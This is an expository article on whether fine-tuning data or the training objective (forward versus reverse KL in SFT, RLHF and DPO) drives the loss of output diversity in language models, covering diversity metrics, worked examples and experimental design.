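# Training data and training objective as causes of output diversity in fine-tuned language models

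## Fine-tuning, training objectives and how output diversity is measured

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, and the model's output diversity is how much those answers differ. To make an assistant, developers take a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, and fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen material. The fine-tuned model's answers usually vary less than the pretrained model's. Researchers call a large loss of diversity "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse".

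Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured a fall in output diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They generated 16 stories for each of 500 writing prompts. The Vendi score, which estimates how many wholly different outputs a set contains, was about 6.9 for a set of 16 stories from the pretrained model and about 2.6 after the full course of fine-tuning.

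A model asked sixteen times for a story may write nearly the same one each time. The cause could be that the example responses in its training data resembled one another and the model learned to copy them. It could also be the training objective, the quantity that fine-tuning minimises or maximises, since some objectives can concentrate probability on a few answers even when the examples are varied. The two causes are hard to separate because each training method uses its own kind of data.

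### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in running text. The main phase of Olmo 3's pretraining used six trillion tokens. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally keeps the pretraining loss but changes the data to prompts paired with example responses. People may write these responses, but often another model, called the teacher, generates them.

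Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The language model then generates responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm. The later group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each response against others drawn for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor sampled responses. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025),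 DPO takes exactly the same pairs as RLHF, so comparing the two is a natural way to study a change in objective while keeping the data fixed.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses prompts and an automatic check, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. It needs no example responses. The Olmo 3 developers run this stage with a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts.

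"Data" and "data variety" mean different things at different stages of fine-tuning. An SFT dataset contains the responses that the model learns to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own samples, and the data supply only the questions and the standard for judging its answers.

### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the argument about objectives turns on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is not symmetric. Let p be the target distribution over possible answers y and q the model's distribution:

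forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero when the model and target distributions match and positive otherwise. The forward KL weights its sum by the target's probabilities, and the reverse KL by the model's. A term of the forward KL becomes very large where the target has probability and the model has almost none, so a model that minimises it spreads its probability to cover the whole target. In the reverse KL, terms become large where the model has probability and the target has almost none. Answers that the model never gives add nothing to the reverse KL, however common they are in the target.

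*Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) fits a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians that has two peaks separated by a region of low probability. The forward-KL fit matches the mean and variance of the whole target, so it is wide, covers both peaks and puts a good deal of probability in the region between them. The reverse-KL fit covers one peak and leaves out the other. For this reason, forward KL is called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

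A small example shows the same thing. Suppose the target gives answers A and C a probability of 0.49 each and a bad answer B only 0.02, and the model can represent only two distributions. The even one gives each answer 1/3, and the lopsided one gives A 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each. Forward KL (in natural logarithms) is 0.32 for the even distribution and 1.58 for the lopsided one, so minimizing it selects the even distribution, which gives the bad answer a probability of 1/3. Reverse KL is 0.68 for the even distribution and 0.63 for the lopsided one, so minimizing it narrowly favors the lopsided one.

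All of this applies only when the model cannot match its target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that if it can, every such divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the model equals the target. Similarly, in practice, a neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained by reverse KL on a ring of seven clusters covered all seven, with some help from a noise setting that they started high and gradually lowered. Large language models are very flexible, so the label "mode-seeking" may predict less about them than the two-hill picture suggests. But a flexible model trained briefly on limited samples can still stop short of its target, and Go and colleagues add that some divergences may make good solutions easier for gradient descent to find.

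### Which method uses which objective

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL divergence KL(p‖q) only by a term that does not depend on the model. Here p is the distribution that produced the training examples and q is the model's distribution. Minimising cross-entropy therefore also minimises forward KL, so SFT trains the model to match the distribution its training data came from.

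In RLHF the usual objective is to maximise

average reward of the model's answers − β · KL(q‖q₀)

where q₀ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model, and β sets how tightly the penalty ties the new model to it. Go and colleagues note that this amounts to minimising the reverse KL to an implicit target, namely the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Reverse KL therefore enters twice, and the two roles have different implications for diversity. As a penalty, it holds the model near a reference policy that is usually more varied than a pure reward-maximiser would be, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit it with preserving diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. As the distance to the reweighted target, it is the mode-seeking divergence that critics blame for collapse.

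Without the penalty, as in the last stage of Olmo 3, the objective is expected reward alone. If one answer earns more than all others, the optimal model always gives that answer. If many answers pass the check equally well, any mixture of them is optimal, so the objective alone does not determine how varied the model's outputs will be.

DPO needs more care, because writers often call it a reverse-KL method and its loss contains no KL term. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective above. At its optimum, the reward of an answer equals β log [q(y)/q₀(y)] plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the difference between two rewards the constant cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only differences. Substituting gives a loss for a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l:

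−log σ( β log [q(w)/q₀(w)] − β log [q(l)/q₀(l)] )

This binary classification loss falls as the model moves probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, relative to the reference policy.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the global optimum, which training may never reach. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, near the reference policy, losses like DPO's behave like a preference term plus a squared penalty on departures from that policy. This penalty is evaluated on the fixed pairs in the dataset, whereas the true KL penalty is evaluated on the model's own current samples. In the paper's summarisation runs, the two penalties moved together while the model stayed close to the reference policy, but diverged when a small β let it move further away. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain the probability of answers that appear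 in no pair. This means that "reverse-KL" describes DPO's derivation better than its individual training steps, and that the choice of pairs is partly a choice of regulariser.

### Measuring output diversity

Every measure here starts from several answers to the same prompt, sixteen in the Olmo 3 study, and averages the result over prompts.

Lexical measures compare wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, records the overlap of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) between a text and some reference texts. Self-BLEU takes the model's other outputs as the references, so a lower value means more variety, the opposite of the remaining diversity scores. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) begins with the number of different n-grams in the outputs. Longer outputs repeat n-grams by chance, so the measure divides by the number that the same quantity of random draws would produce.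 With U different n-grams among T in total and a vocabulary of size V,

EAD = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) )

Karouzos and colleagues average this over n from 1 to 5.

Semantic measures compare the meanings of outputs. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing texts of similar meaning close together. Mean pairwise embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs, so it is 0 when all sixteen answers have the same vector. Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for each pair is P(entailment) − P(contradiction), averaged over both directions, and the measure is one minus the mean of these scores. It is near 0 when the outputs imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict one another more than they imply one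 another.

The Vendi score of K outputs is the exponential of the entropy of a K-by-K matrix's eigenvalues, where the matrix holds the outputs' pairwise cosine similarities divided by K. The score is 1 if the outputs are identical and K if every pair has a similarity of 0. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers are the same, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities. Four answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a collision probability of 0.52. Its inverse, here about 1.9, is the effective number of answers, which would be 4 if all were equally likely. Long texts are almost never identical, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also uses a version that averages the similarity between outputs,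 scored from 0 to 1. The inverse of this average is also an effective number, but it is not interchangeable with the Vendi score. The two outputs above, with similarity 0.8, have an effective number of about 1.1 by this measure when pairs of an output with itself are included.

Skobelev and colleagues then divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it is meant to imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the population. Most studies of collapse instead compare a fine-tuned model with its pretrained parent, but a model can lose variety relative to its parent while coming closer to the variety of real people.

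Lexical and semantic measures can give opposite verdicts on the same texts. Take two pairs of very short stories:

- Pair 1: "The sailor came home alive." / "A mariner returned safely."
- Pair 2: "The sailor came home alive." / "The sailor came home dead."

Any measure based on distinct words rates pair 1 as more varied than pair 2, because all nine words in pair 1 are different, while pair 2 has only six distinct words out of ten. But pair 1 tells the same story twice, so an ideal entailment classifier would give it a diversity of 0. The classifier would give pair 2 the maximum score of 2, because its two endings are incompatible. An embedding model might well also rate pair 1 as more varied, since both sentences of pair 2 are about a sailor's return.

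The Olmo 3 stories changed in a similar way. Between the pretrained model and the final reasoning version, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The fine-tuned model used a richer vocabulary to tell a narrower set of stories, though its entailment-based score of 1.12 still indicated that the stories were slightly contradictory on average. EAD alone would have shown no collapse. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of work on output variation, cites a similar finding from other work, in which stories had distinct wording but largely redundant plots.

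### Why quality has to appear beside diversity

Random tokens are as diverse as text can be, so high diversity doesn't show that text is good. Diversity can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the pretrained Olmo 3 model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final reasoning version on 93%. Wrong answers differ from one another and from the right one, so removing them lowers any of the measures above, even though it improves the model.

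Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by recomputing embedding distance on the correct outputs alone. The share of the fall in distance that remains, and so counts as genuine narrowing, ranged from under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, such as using a required format.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a diversity measure that accounts for quality, called effective semantic diversity. They adapted 108 competitive-programming problems into open-ended tasks, sampled 32 programs for each, and ran the programs on test inputs. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test, and two valid programs are equivalent if they return the same output on every test. The simplest version of the score is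 the number of non-equivalent valid programs divided by 32. For 100 creative-writing prompts, they had a language model judge quality and similarity.

In their results, whether diversity rises or falls depends on the measure. From SFT models to preference-tuned ones, unadjusted embedding diversity of programs fell by 1.86 standard deviations, while effective semantic diversity rose by 0.77. For stories, unadjusted diversity fell by 2.39 and effective diversity rose by 1.54, both measured by the judge. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. So preference tuning made the good answers less varied, but produced enough additional good ones to raise effective diversity. The models come from public families in which data and method change together from stage to stage, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

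Shypula and colleagues prefer the pairwise version of the score when the number of valid programs varies. However, their definition counts a valid program paired with an invalid one as different, so failures can raise the score. If 16 of 32 programs fail and the other 16 are all equivalent, the score is 0.52. If the failures are repaired so that all 32 programs are equivalent, it drops to 0. Their formula for stories avoids this by multiplying by the quality of both texts.

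How much variety is desirable also depends on the request. Dhingra gives the example of a question about managing severe chronic pain, for which good answers should agree on drug interactions and safe doses but vary widely in the treatments they cover.

### What "data matters more than the objective" could mean

The claim that training data matter more than the training objective for output diversity can mean at least three things, and an experiment can support one and count against another. It can mean that changing the data affects diversity more than changing the objective does, over the ranges that the experiment tried. It can mean that data account for a larger share of the differences in diversity among many trained models, which has to be tested by training models on several datasets with each of several objectives. It can also mean that data set a limit on diversity that no choice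 of objective can overcome.

Suppose a researcher trains four models and finds these effective numbers of answers (the figures are invented):

| | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | 2 | 2 |
| Broad data | 10 | 4 |

Broad data add 5 effective answers over narrow data, averaged over objectives, while objective A adds 3 over objective B, averaged over datasets. Data therefore have the larger effect on the range reading. They also do on the variance reading, where they account for 58% of the variance, against 21% for the objective and 21% for the interaction between them. The limit reading is less clear-cut, because narrow data limit both objectives to 2 effective answers, but objective B also limits broad data to 4. Testing only narrow data would miss the effect of the objective, since switching from A to B cuts diversity by more than half on broad data.

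The range and variance readings also depend on which datasets and objectives the researcher included. Changing from a dataset from one teacher to a dataset from fifty is a bigger change than moving between two values of β, and there is no common unit for making the two changes equal. The limit reading avoids this problem but is harder to establish, because it covers objectives that nobody has tried.

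Karouzos and colleagues' paper shows how easily the readings can be confused. In the abstract, they conclude that data composition determines diversity collapse during training. In the discussion, they say more specifically that data composition determines when and how sharply diversity falls, "but not the floor itself", and they suggest that a change of algorithm appears necessary to shift the floor. On the limit reading, this is evidence against the claim.

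## What makes fine-tuning data diverse or narrow

"Data composition", the factor that Karouzos and colleagues name in their abstract, could refer to many properties of a dataset, and so could "data diversity". Four of them matter here:

- the breadth of the prompts, meaning how many tasks, topics and wordings they cover
- the variety of the responses to any one prompt
- the number of sources (people or models) that wrote the responses, and how independent those sources are
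- the variety of preference pairs, both between the two responses in a pair and from one pair to the next

The variety of responses to one prompt bears directly on output diversity, because output diversity also concerns one prompt at a time. Let X be a prompt drawn from the dataset and Y its response. The dataset's entropy H, a measure of unpredictability, splits into two parts:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X)

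H(X) measures how varied the prompts are, and H(Y | X) measures how varied the responses to the same prompt are. SFT normally computes its loss only on the response, so it trains the model towards the dataset's distribution of Y given X. A dataset whose prompts range from tax law to haiku can have high total entropy even if it contains only one way of answering each prompt.

The sources affect H(Y | X). If S is the source that wrote a response, then

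H(Y | X) = H(Y | X, S) + I(Y; S | X)

The first term on the right is the average variety of a single source's answers to a prompt. The mutual information I(Y; S | X) measures how much the sources differ from one another, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of sources. If five writers each have one fixed answer to a prompt, together they supply at most five effective answers, and a single writer whose answers vary may supply more.

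The breadth of prompts in a dataset can affect output diversity only if the model generalises across prompts. Suppose a dataset contains a hundred requests for a cat's name, each worded slightly differently and each with one answer. A model that memorised each wording separately would learn one name per wording, while a model that treated them all as the same request would learn a range of names for it.

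Preference pairs train a model to favor one response over another rather than to reproduce either. If annotators split evenly between answers A and B, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is the same as in the reference policy. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the model shifts probability from B to A. Agreement across pairs therefore pushes the model towards narrower output, while disagreement limits that push. Within a pair, any opening that both responses share cancels out of the loss, so two nearly identical responses train the model only on where they differ. Drawing the responses from several models is one way to make them differ more.

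### Hard cases

A dataset of a million prompts, each answered once by the same teacher model, is very broad in its prompts, but its responses are narrow if the teacher's are, because the training target for each prompt is the teacher's own distribution. If the teacher effectively has two answers to a request, a student that imitates it perfectly also has two, and adding prompts only makes the imitation more accurate.

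*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares Llama models of two sizes fine-tuned on data from one model, from several models and from people, and scores their lexical diversity from 0 to 100. With data from one model, the larger Llama model scored between 55.1 and 57.2, depending on the size of the model that wrote the data. It scored 56.2 to 61.7 with data from several models and 61.5 with human data. The order was reversed for the smaller Llama model, which scored 53.7 with data from one model, 53.0 with data from several and 52.1 with human data. The score measures variety across a corpus of responses, so it doesn't measure how much repeated answers to one prompt differ.

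Five teachers that developers trained on one another's outputs count as five sources, but they may have almost no independence. If each teacher has two equally likely answers to a prompt and no two teachers share an answer, the pooled data have 10 effective answers. The pool has 2 if all five teachers have the same two answers, and about 3.3 if they share one answer and each has a second of its own. Teachers' answers may overlap like this even if the teachers were not trained on one another's outputs. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) uses 100 open-ended queries known to draw similar answers from different models as well as from the same model.

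Papers that credit "teacher diversity" with a benefit do not always isolate it. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), a paper on a reasoning model for telecommunications, attributes higher accuracy to a mixture of teachers. But the multi-teacher data also came from generators matched to categories of example, while the single teacher wrote its reasoning "source-blind". After SFT alone, the multi-teacher model was less accurate, scoring 68.0 against 72.0 on one benchmark and 42.0 against 59.0 on another. It scored higher only after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. None of these figures measure output diversity.

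Ten paraphrases of one answer vary in wording but not in meaning, so we might expect a model trained on them to learn to vary only its wording. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, ran a version of this experiment. For each factual question, they had a language model write several rewordings of the reference answer at increasing sampling temperatures. They discarded any set whose answers did not all mean the same thing. They then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT, using each rewording as a separate example.

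Training on varied wording raised overall semantic entropy, which is computed by grouping a model's sampled answers by meaning and taking the entropy of the group sizes. The increase was largest on questions that the model got wrong. With a threshold set so that 80% of correct answers fell below it, the share of wrong answers below it dropped from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. So the answers became more varied in meaning, mainly where the model had no reliable answer. This helps to detect errors, which was the paper's purpose, but it is of little use to someone who wants several good answers.

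In the same work, Li, Dai and Li also built preference pairs in which the preferred response listed varied phrasings and the rejected response listed near-repeats. This rewards variety within one response, which differs from variety between responses. Dhingra draws this distinction in a table of earlier studies, one of which found that alignment made separate answers more alike but increased the number of perspectives in each.

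The last case is a dataset in which many people each answer one of many similar prompts. It has one response per prompt, but it resembles the cat-name example, and a model that generalises across the prompts could learn a wide distribution from it. Evidence from education suggests that this does not happen reliably. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written maths items and essay feedback with human-written equivalents. The outputs of directly prompted models had 78% higher Self-BLEU and 51% higher embedding similarity than the human texts. Post-training on human-written material reduced the similarity, but mostly through surface features, and it barely widened the range of instructional forms. Tan and colleagues call for richer instructional data, suggesting that the human material may itself have been too conventional.

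Another possible explanation is that a model learns little from an unusual answer that it sees only once. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 950 general examples plus 35 metaphors, five of which answered the exact prompts they later used for testing. An added metaphor that the model already favoured appeared in 48% to 92% of 100 samples. When the added metaphor was an odd one, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not learn it and still compared time to a river in 48% of samples. It learned the odd metaphor only after five to seven copies.

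Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can amplify convergence but not introduce it, so more varied data might not directly fix it. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because adding a handful of copies of an answer did make it the model's new favourite. They also added only one answer per topic and never trained on many different answers to the same prompt, so it remains unclear whether that would broaden the output.

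### The macro-to-micro study

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to vary dataset diversity in *From Macro to Micro*, published at AAAI 2026. They collected 117,000 prompts from public datasets and replaced the original responses with new ones written by a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron. From this pool they built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. For each method of controlling diversity, they typically made seven datasets, ranging from the least diverse the method allowed (0%) to the most diverse (100%).

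One study measured diversity at the macro level by converting texts to embeddings and grouping them into about 2,000 clusters of similar meaning. A low-diversity dataset draws its examples from few clusters, and a high-diversity dataset draws them from many. At the meso level, the study used a language model to tag each text with its purposes, such as "Spelling and Grammar Check", then merged similar tags into about 5,000 groups. A dataset that covers more of these groups is more diverse.

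The micro level concerns tokens. Li and colleagues kept only tokens that occur between 10 and 500 times in the pool, because the most common ones are mostly words like "the" and the rarest are mostly names and typos. One algorithm removes the examples with the most unique tokens until the pool contains a chosen number of token types. A second then picks examples that cover those types as evenly as possible. They applied all three levels to the prompts and, separately, to the responses.

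They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset. A judge model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, where a score of 50 means a tie. From the slopes that Li and colleagues fitted, the change in score from the least to the most diverse dataset, in points, was:

| Dataset size | Prompts: macro | Prompts: meso | Prompts: micro | Responses: macro | Responses: meso | Responses: micro |
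|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.37 | 4.93 | −5.45 | 0.73 | 3.61 | 5.35 |
| 20,000 | 1.67 | 3.75 | −2.83 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 6.68 |
| 30,000 | 1.45 | 2.07 | −1.80 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 10.06 |

A wider range of topics or purposes raised the score a little. A wider range of response tokens raised it most, though with 10,000 examples it did only slightly better than varied prompt tags. A wider range of prompt tokens lowered the score at every dataset size. The percentages are scaled to each method's own extremes, so going from 0% to 100% adds a different amount of variety in each column.

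Several checks support the result for response tokens. It persisted when Li and colleagues held responses to about 500 tokens, an important check because response length correlated more strongly with the score (0.73) than any other property they measured. It also held for Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B, and on two benchmarks that need no judge. But it disappeared when they counted whole words instead of the model's tokens, which is hard to explain if rich vocabulary is what helps. Other measures of variety even correlated negatively with the score. Across the datasets of 10,000 examples, the correlation for average embedding distance between responses was −0.44. The main judge model had also generated the training responses, although two other judges gave similar trends.

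Li and colleagues measured task performance, not how much a model's answers differed when it was sampled repeatedly on one prompt, so a model that gave the same excellent answer sixteen times would score as well as one that gave sixteen different excellent answers. In every dataset, each prompt had one response from one teacher, and "response diversity" meant the range of tokens across responses to different prompts. The study is therefore not evidence that diverse data produce diverse outputs.

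### Studies of instruction diversity

The same caution applies to the best-known work on broad prompts, or "instruction diversity". In the clearest experiment, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*) trained small models on an artificial task, replacing one string of letters with another inside a longer string. Each replacement rule counts as an instruction. With the training set fixed at a million examples, models that saw fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while models that saw 1,000 or more always did, even with few examples per rule. A pretrained Llama-2 model showed a similar trend on a harder version of the task.

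This is strong evidence that a broad range of prompts helps a model handle new tasks, but it cannot tell us about output diversity. Each input has exactly one correct output, so the better the model, the closer its effective number of answers is to 1.

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, worked with ordinary assistant data. They scored a subset A of a pool V by

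d(A) = Σ (over v in V) of the largest similarity between v and any member of A

which is high when every prompt in the pool has a close relative in the subset. Their algorithm adds examples one at a time to maximise a weighted sum of this score and response quality. Compared with choosing by quality alone, it raised the average reward-model score by 1.5% and the score on the worst tenth of prompts by 5.2%, while the best cases hardly changed. "Robust" in the title refers to those worst cases: the model fails less often on unfamiliar requests. Its answers to any one request could still be identical.

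Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, studied the variety of responses more directly by testing whether a fixed number of annotations should cover more prompts or more responses per prompt. They compared 24,000 prompts with two ranked responses each, 16,000 with three and 12,000 with four. After SFT of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the average reward scores were 52.6, 54.2 and 55.1, respectively. GPT-4's comparison of outputs from a larger model also favored more responses per prompt.

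However, their SFT trains only on the top-ranked response, so each prompt still contributes one answer, and a longer ranking just makes that answer more likely to be good. Preference ranking optimization, which they use alongside SFT, trains on the whole ranking, but it teaches the model to favour some responses over others, not to reproduce them all. The additional responses also came from two other models, so the number of sources grew with the number of responses. Song and colleagues measured reward and GPT-4's preferences, neither of which reflects how much a model's answers to one prompt vary.

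The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) uses "instruction diversity" to mean several phrasings of the same task, though the term is easily misread as many different tasks. If all the phrasings have the same answer, they train the model to give the same response however the user words the request. Another survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), links diverse instructions to better performance and robustness, and notes that there is no accepted measure of how diverse an instruction dataset is.

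### What a clean manipulation needs

An experiment on data diversity should change one of the four properties and keep the rest of the dataset constant. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a useful design for this, although its purpose was to study safety training. It pairs one fixed set of harmful prompts with four types of response: a single stock refusal, a random choice among ten stock refusals, safe responses written by a model, and those responses rewritten in ten styles. Because the prompts stay the same, topic can't explain differences in the results. The step from one stock refusal to ten mostly isolates one property, but the later steps also change length, style and probably quality.

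Six things need to be equal between the narrow and the broad dataset:

- Size, including the number of training steps, because Li and colleagues found that larger datasets generally gave better models and Fortier and colleagues found that a few extra copies of one example could change a model's favourite answer.
- Length, because longer responses have more room to differ and tend to score better.
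- Quality, because wrong answers add variety of an unwanted kind. Matching quality needs care, since Bukharin and colleagues found that selecting for quality alone made their dataset less diverse.
- Format, because Fortier and colleagues brought out favourite metaphors for four of five topics just by adding 30 examples of the format on other topics. A less common sentence pattern gave less convergence.
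- Topic mix, because requests for poems allow more answers than requests for sums.
- The starting model, because what a model learns from an example depends on what it already tends to produce.

One design for testing the diversity of responses to the same prompt meets most of these conditions. A researcher takes 1,000 prompts and samples ten responses to each from one teacher. The broad dataset includes all ten. The narrow dataset repeats one of them, chosen at random for each prompt, ten times. Both datasets have 10,000 examples, the same prompts and the same teacher, and the random choice makes their length, quality and format equal on average. The model will memorise the repeated responses sooner, so the researcher should compare the two runs at several points in training. Testing the effect of the number of sources is harder, because replacing nine of the teacher's responses with responses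 from nine other teachers also changes style, length and quality.

The researcher should also measure how varied the finished datasets are, because a dataset built to be broad may still contain ten versions of one idea. After training, both models should answer the same test prompts with the same sampling settings.

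## Why the training objective alone does not fix output diversity

A common explanation of diversity collapse is based on the training objective and leaves out the dataset. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Reverse KL* that RLHF and DPO make a model's answers less varied because they use reverse KL. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it lets a model drop some of the modes (clusters of likely answers) in its target.

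Wang and colleagues call the move to reverse KL only "one plausible explanation" for collapse, and they expect the choice of divergence to matter most when the model is "under-specified". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, arguing that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a remedy. Each step of the argument needs further assumptions to support the conclusion, and most of them concern the data.

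### The cost of a missing answer

Reverse KL penalizes missing answers far less than forward KL does. Suppose a model never produces a group of answers that has total probability a under the target distribution, but keeps the other answers in their original proportions. Its reverse KL is −log(1 − a), which is 0.36 if the group has 30% of the target probability and 0.69 if it has half. Its forward KL is infinite.

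Reverse KL does penalize a model for dropping answers. *TMPO* (2026), a more recent counterpart to *Beyond Reverse KL* for diffusion models (which mostly generate images), claims that under reverse KL a policy can "collapse to a single mode without penalty". That isn't quite right. A dropped answer's own term in the sum is zero, but the model has to put the lost probability on the answers it keeps, which raises their terms. If the target has 100 equally likely answers and the model gives only one, the reverse KL is log 100, or about 4.6. A model that can represent all 100 lowers its loss by doing so.

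Forward KL, for its part, protects rare answers less than the word "infinite" suggests. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound for a model that keeps the group but shrinks its probability from a to b:

KL(p‖q) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

If a group of answers makes up 30% of the training data but only 1% of the model's output, the SFT loss is at least 0.78 nats above its minimum. If a group's share falls from 1% to 0.01%, a larger relative drop, the loss can rise by as little as 0.04 nats. An SFT model can therefore lose nearly all of its rare answers with little effect on its loss.

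Cross-entropy trains a model to cover its target, which in SFT is the distribution behind the examples, however narrow that is. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, observed a collapse in diversity under this objective. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, by SFT on about 30,000 rephrased math questions, then sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. The longer the training ran, the less the solutions varied in their final answers, arithmetic steps and meaning, until the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning.

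Fewer errors don't fully explain the loss of diversity. The chance that at least one of several attempts was right peaked early and then fell, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Dang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a flexible model trained for a long time on fixed examples can become much more confident than its accuracy justifies. Whatever the cause, diversity fell under a training loss that is supposed to be mass-covering.

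The difference between forward and reverse KL also shrinks once a model is flexible enough to match its target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* with a model that could set the probability of each outcome separately. With either divergence, the model recovered the whole of a two-peaked target. When a model is close to its target, the direction of the KL matters little in principle, because Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses to guarantee diversity under forward KL, also holds for reverse KL.

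The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the opposite prediction from the same label, using mode-seeking to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. In its account, forward KL stretches the model to cover a new target and pulls probability away from what it knew before, while reverse KL lets the model shift one mode towards the reward and leave the others alone. The textbook is about knowledge across tasks, not repeated answers to one prompt, so both predictions could be true, but the label "mode-seeking" doesn't by itself settle what a model will lose.

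### The target of preference tuning

The second step of the argument, that preference tuning uses reverse KL, is correct for the usual RLHF objective, and a short derivation shows what the divergence measures the distance to. Keep q for the model and q₀ for the reference policy, and write r(y) for the reward of answer y. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / q₀(y)]

Now define a distribution q* by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

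q*(y) = q₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [q*(y)/q₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels the q₀ terms and leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Z doesn't depend on the model, so raising the penalised reward is the same as lowering the reverse KL to q*. The reverse KL is zero when the model equals q*, so q* is the best possible model.

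The argument about mode-seeking concerns how a model might fall short of q*, but it leaves out how varied q* itself is. That depends on the reference policy q₀, which comes from pretraining and SFT and so carries the variety of the earlier data; the reward r, which comes from preference pairs or an automatic check; and β, which the developer chooses. Lambert writes in the slides for his RLHF course that a large β barely changes the reference policy, while a small one concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward.

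The reward makes it hard to separate the effects of the data from those of the objective. It is part of the quantity that training maximises, so it belongs to the objective, but its values come from the data. In RLHF, they come from people's choices between particular responses, and in DPO the model learns them directly from the preference pairs. Two developers who use the same code and the same β but different preference pairs therefore train towards different targets.

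Not every method has this target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the equivalence with reverse KL requires the penalty, which some reinforcement learning on checkable answers omits, as in the last stage of Olmo 3. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that, even with a penalty, GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL by accident.

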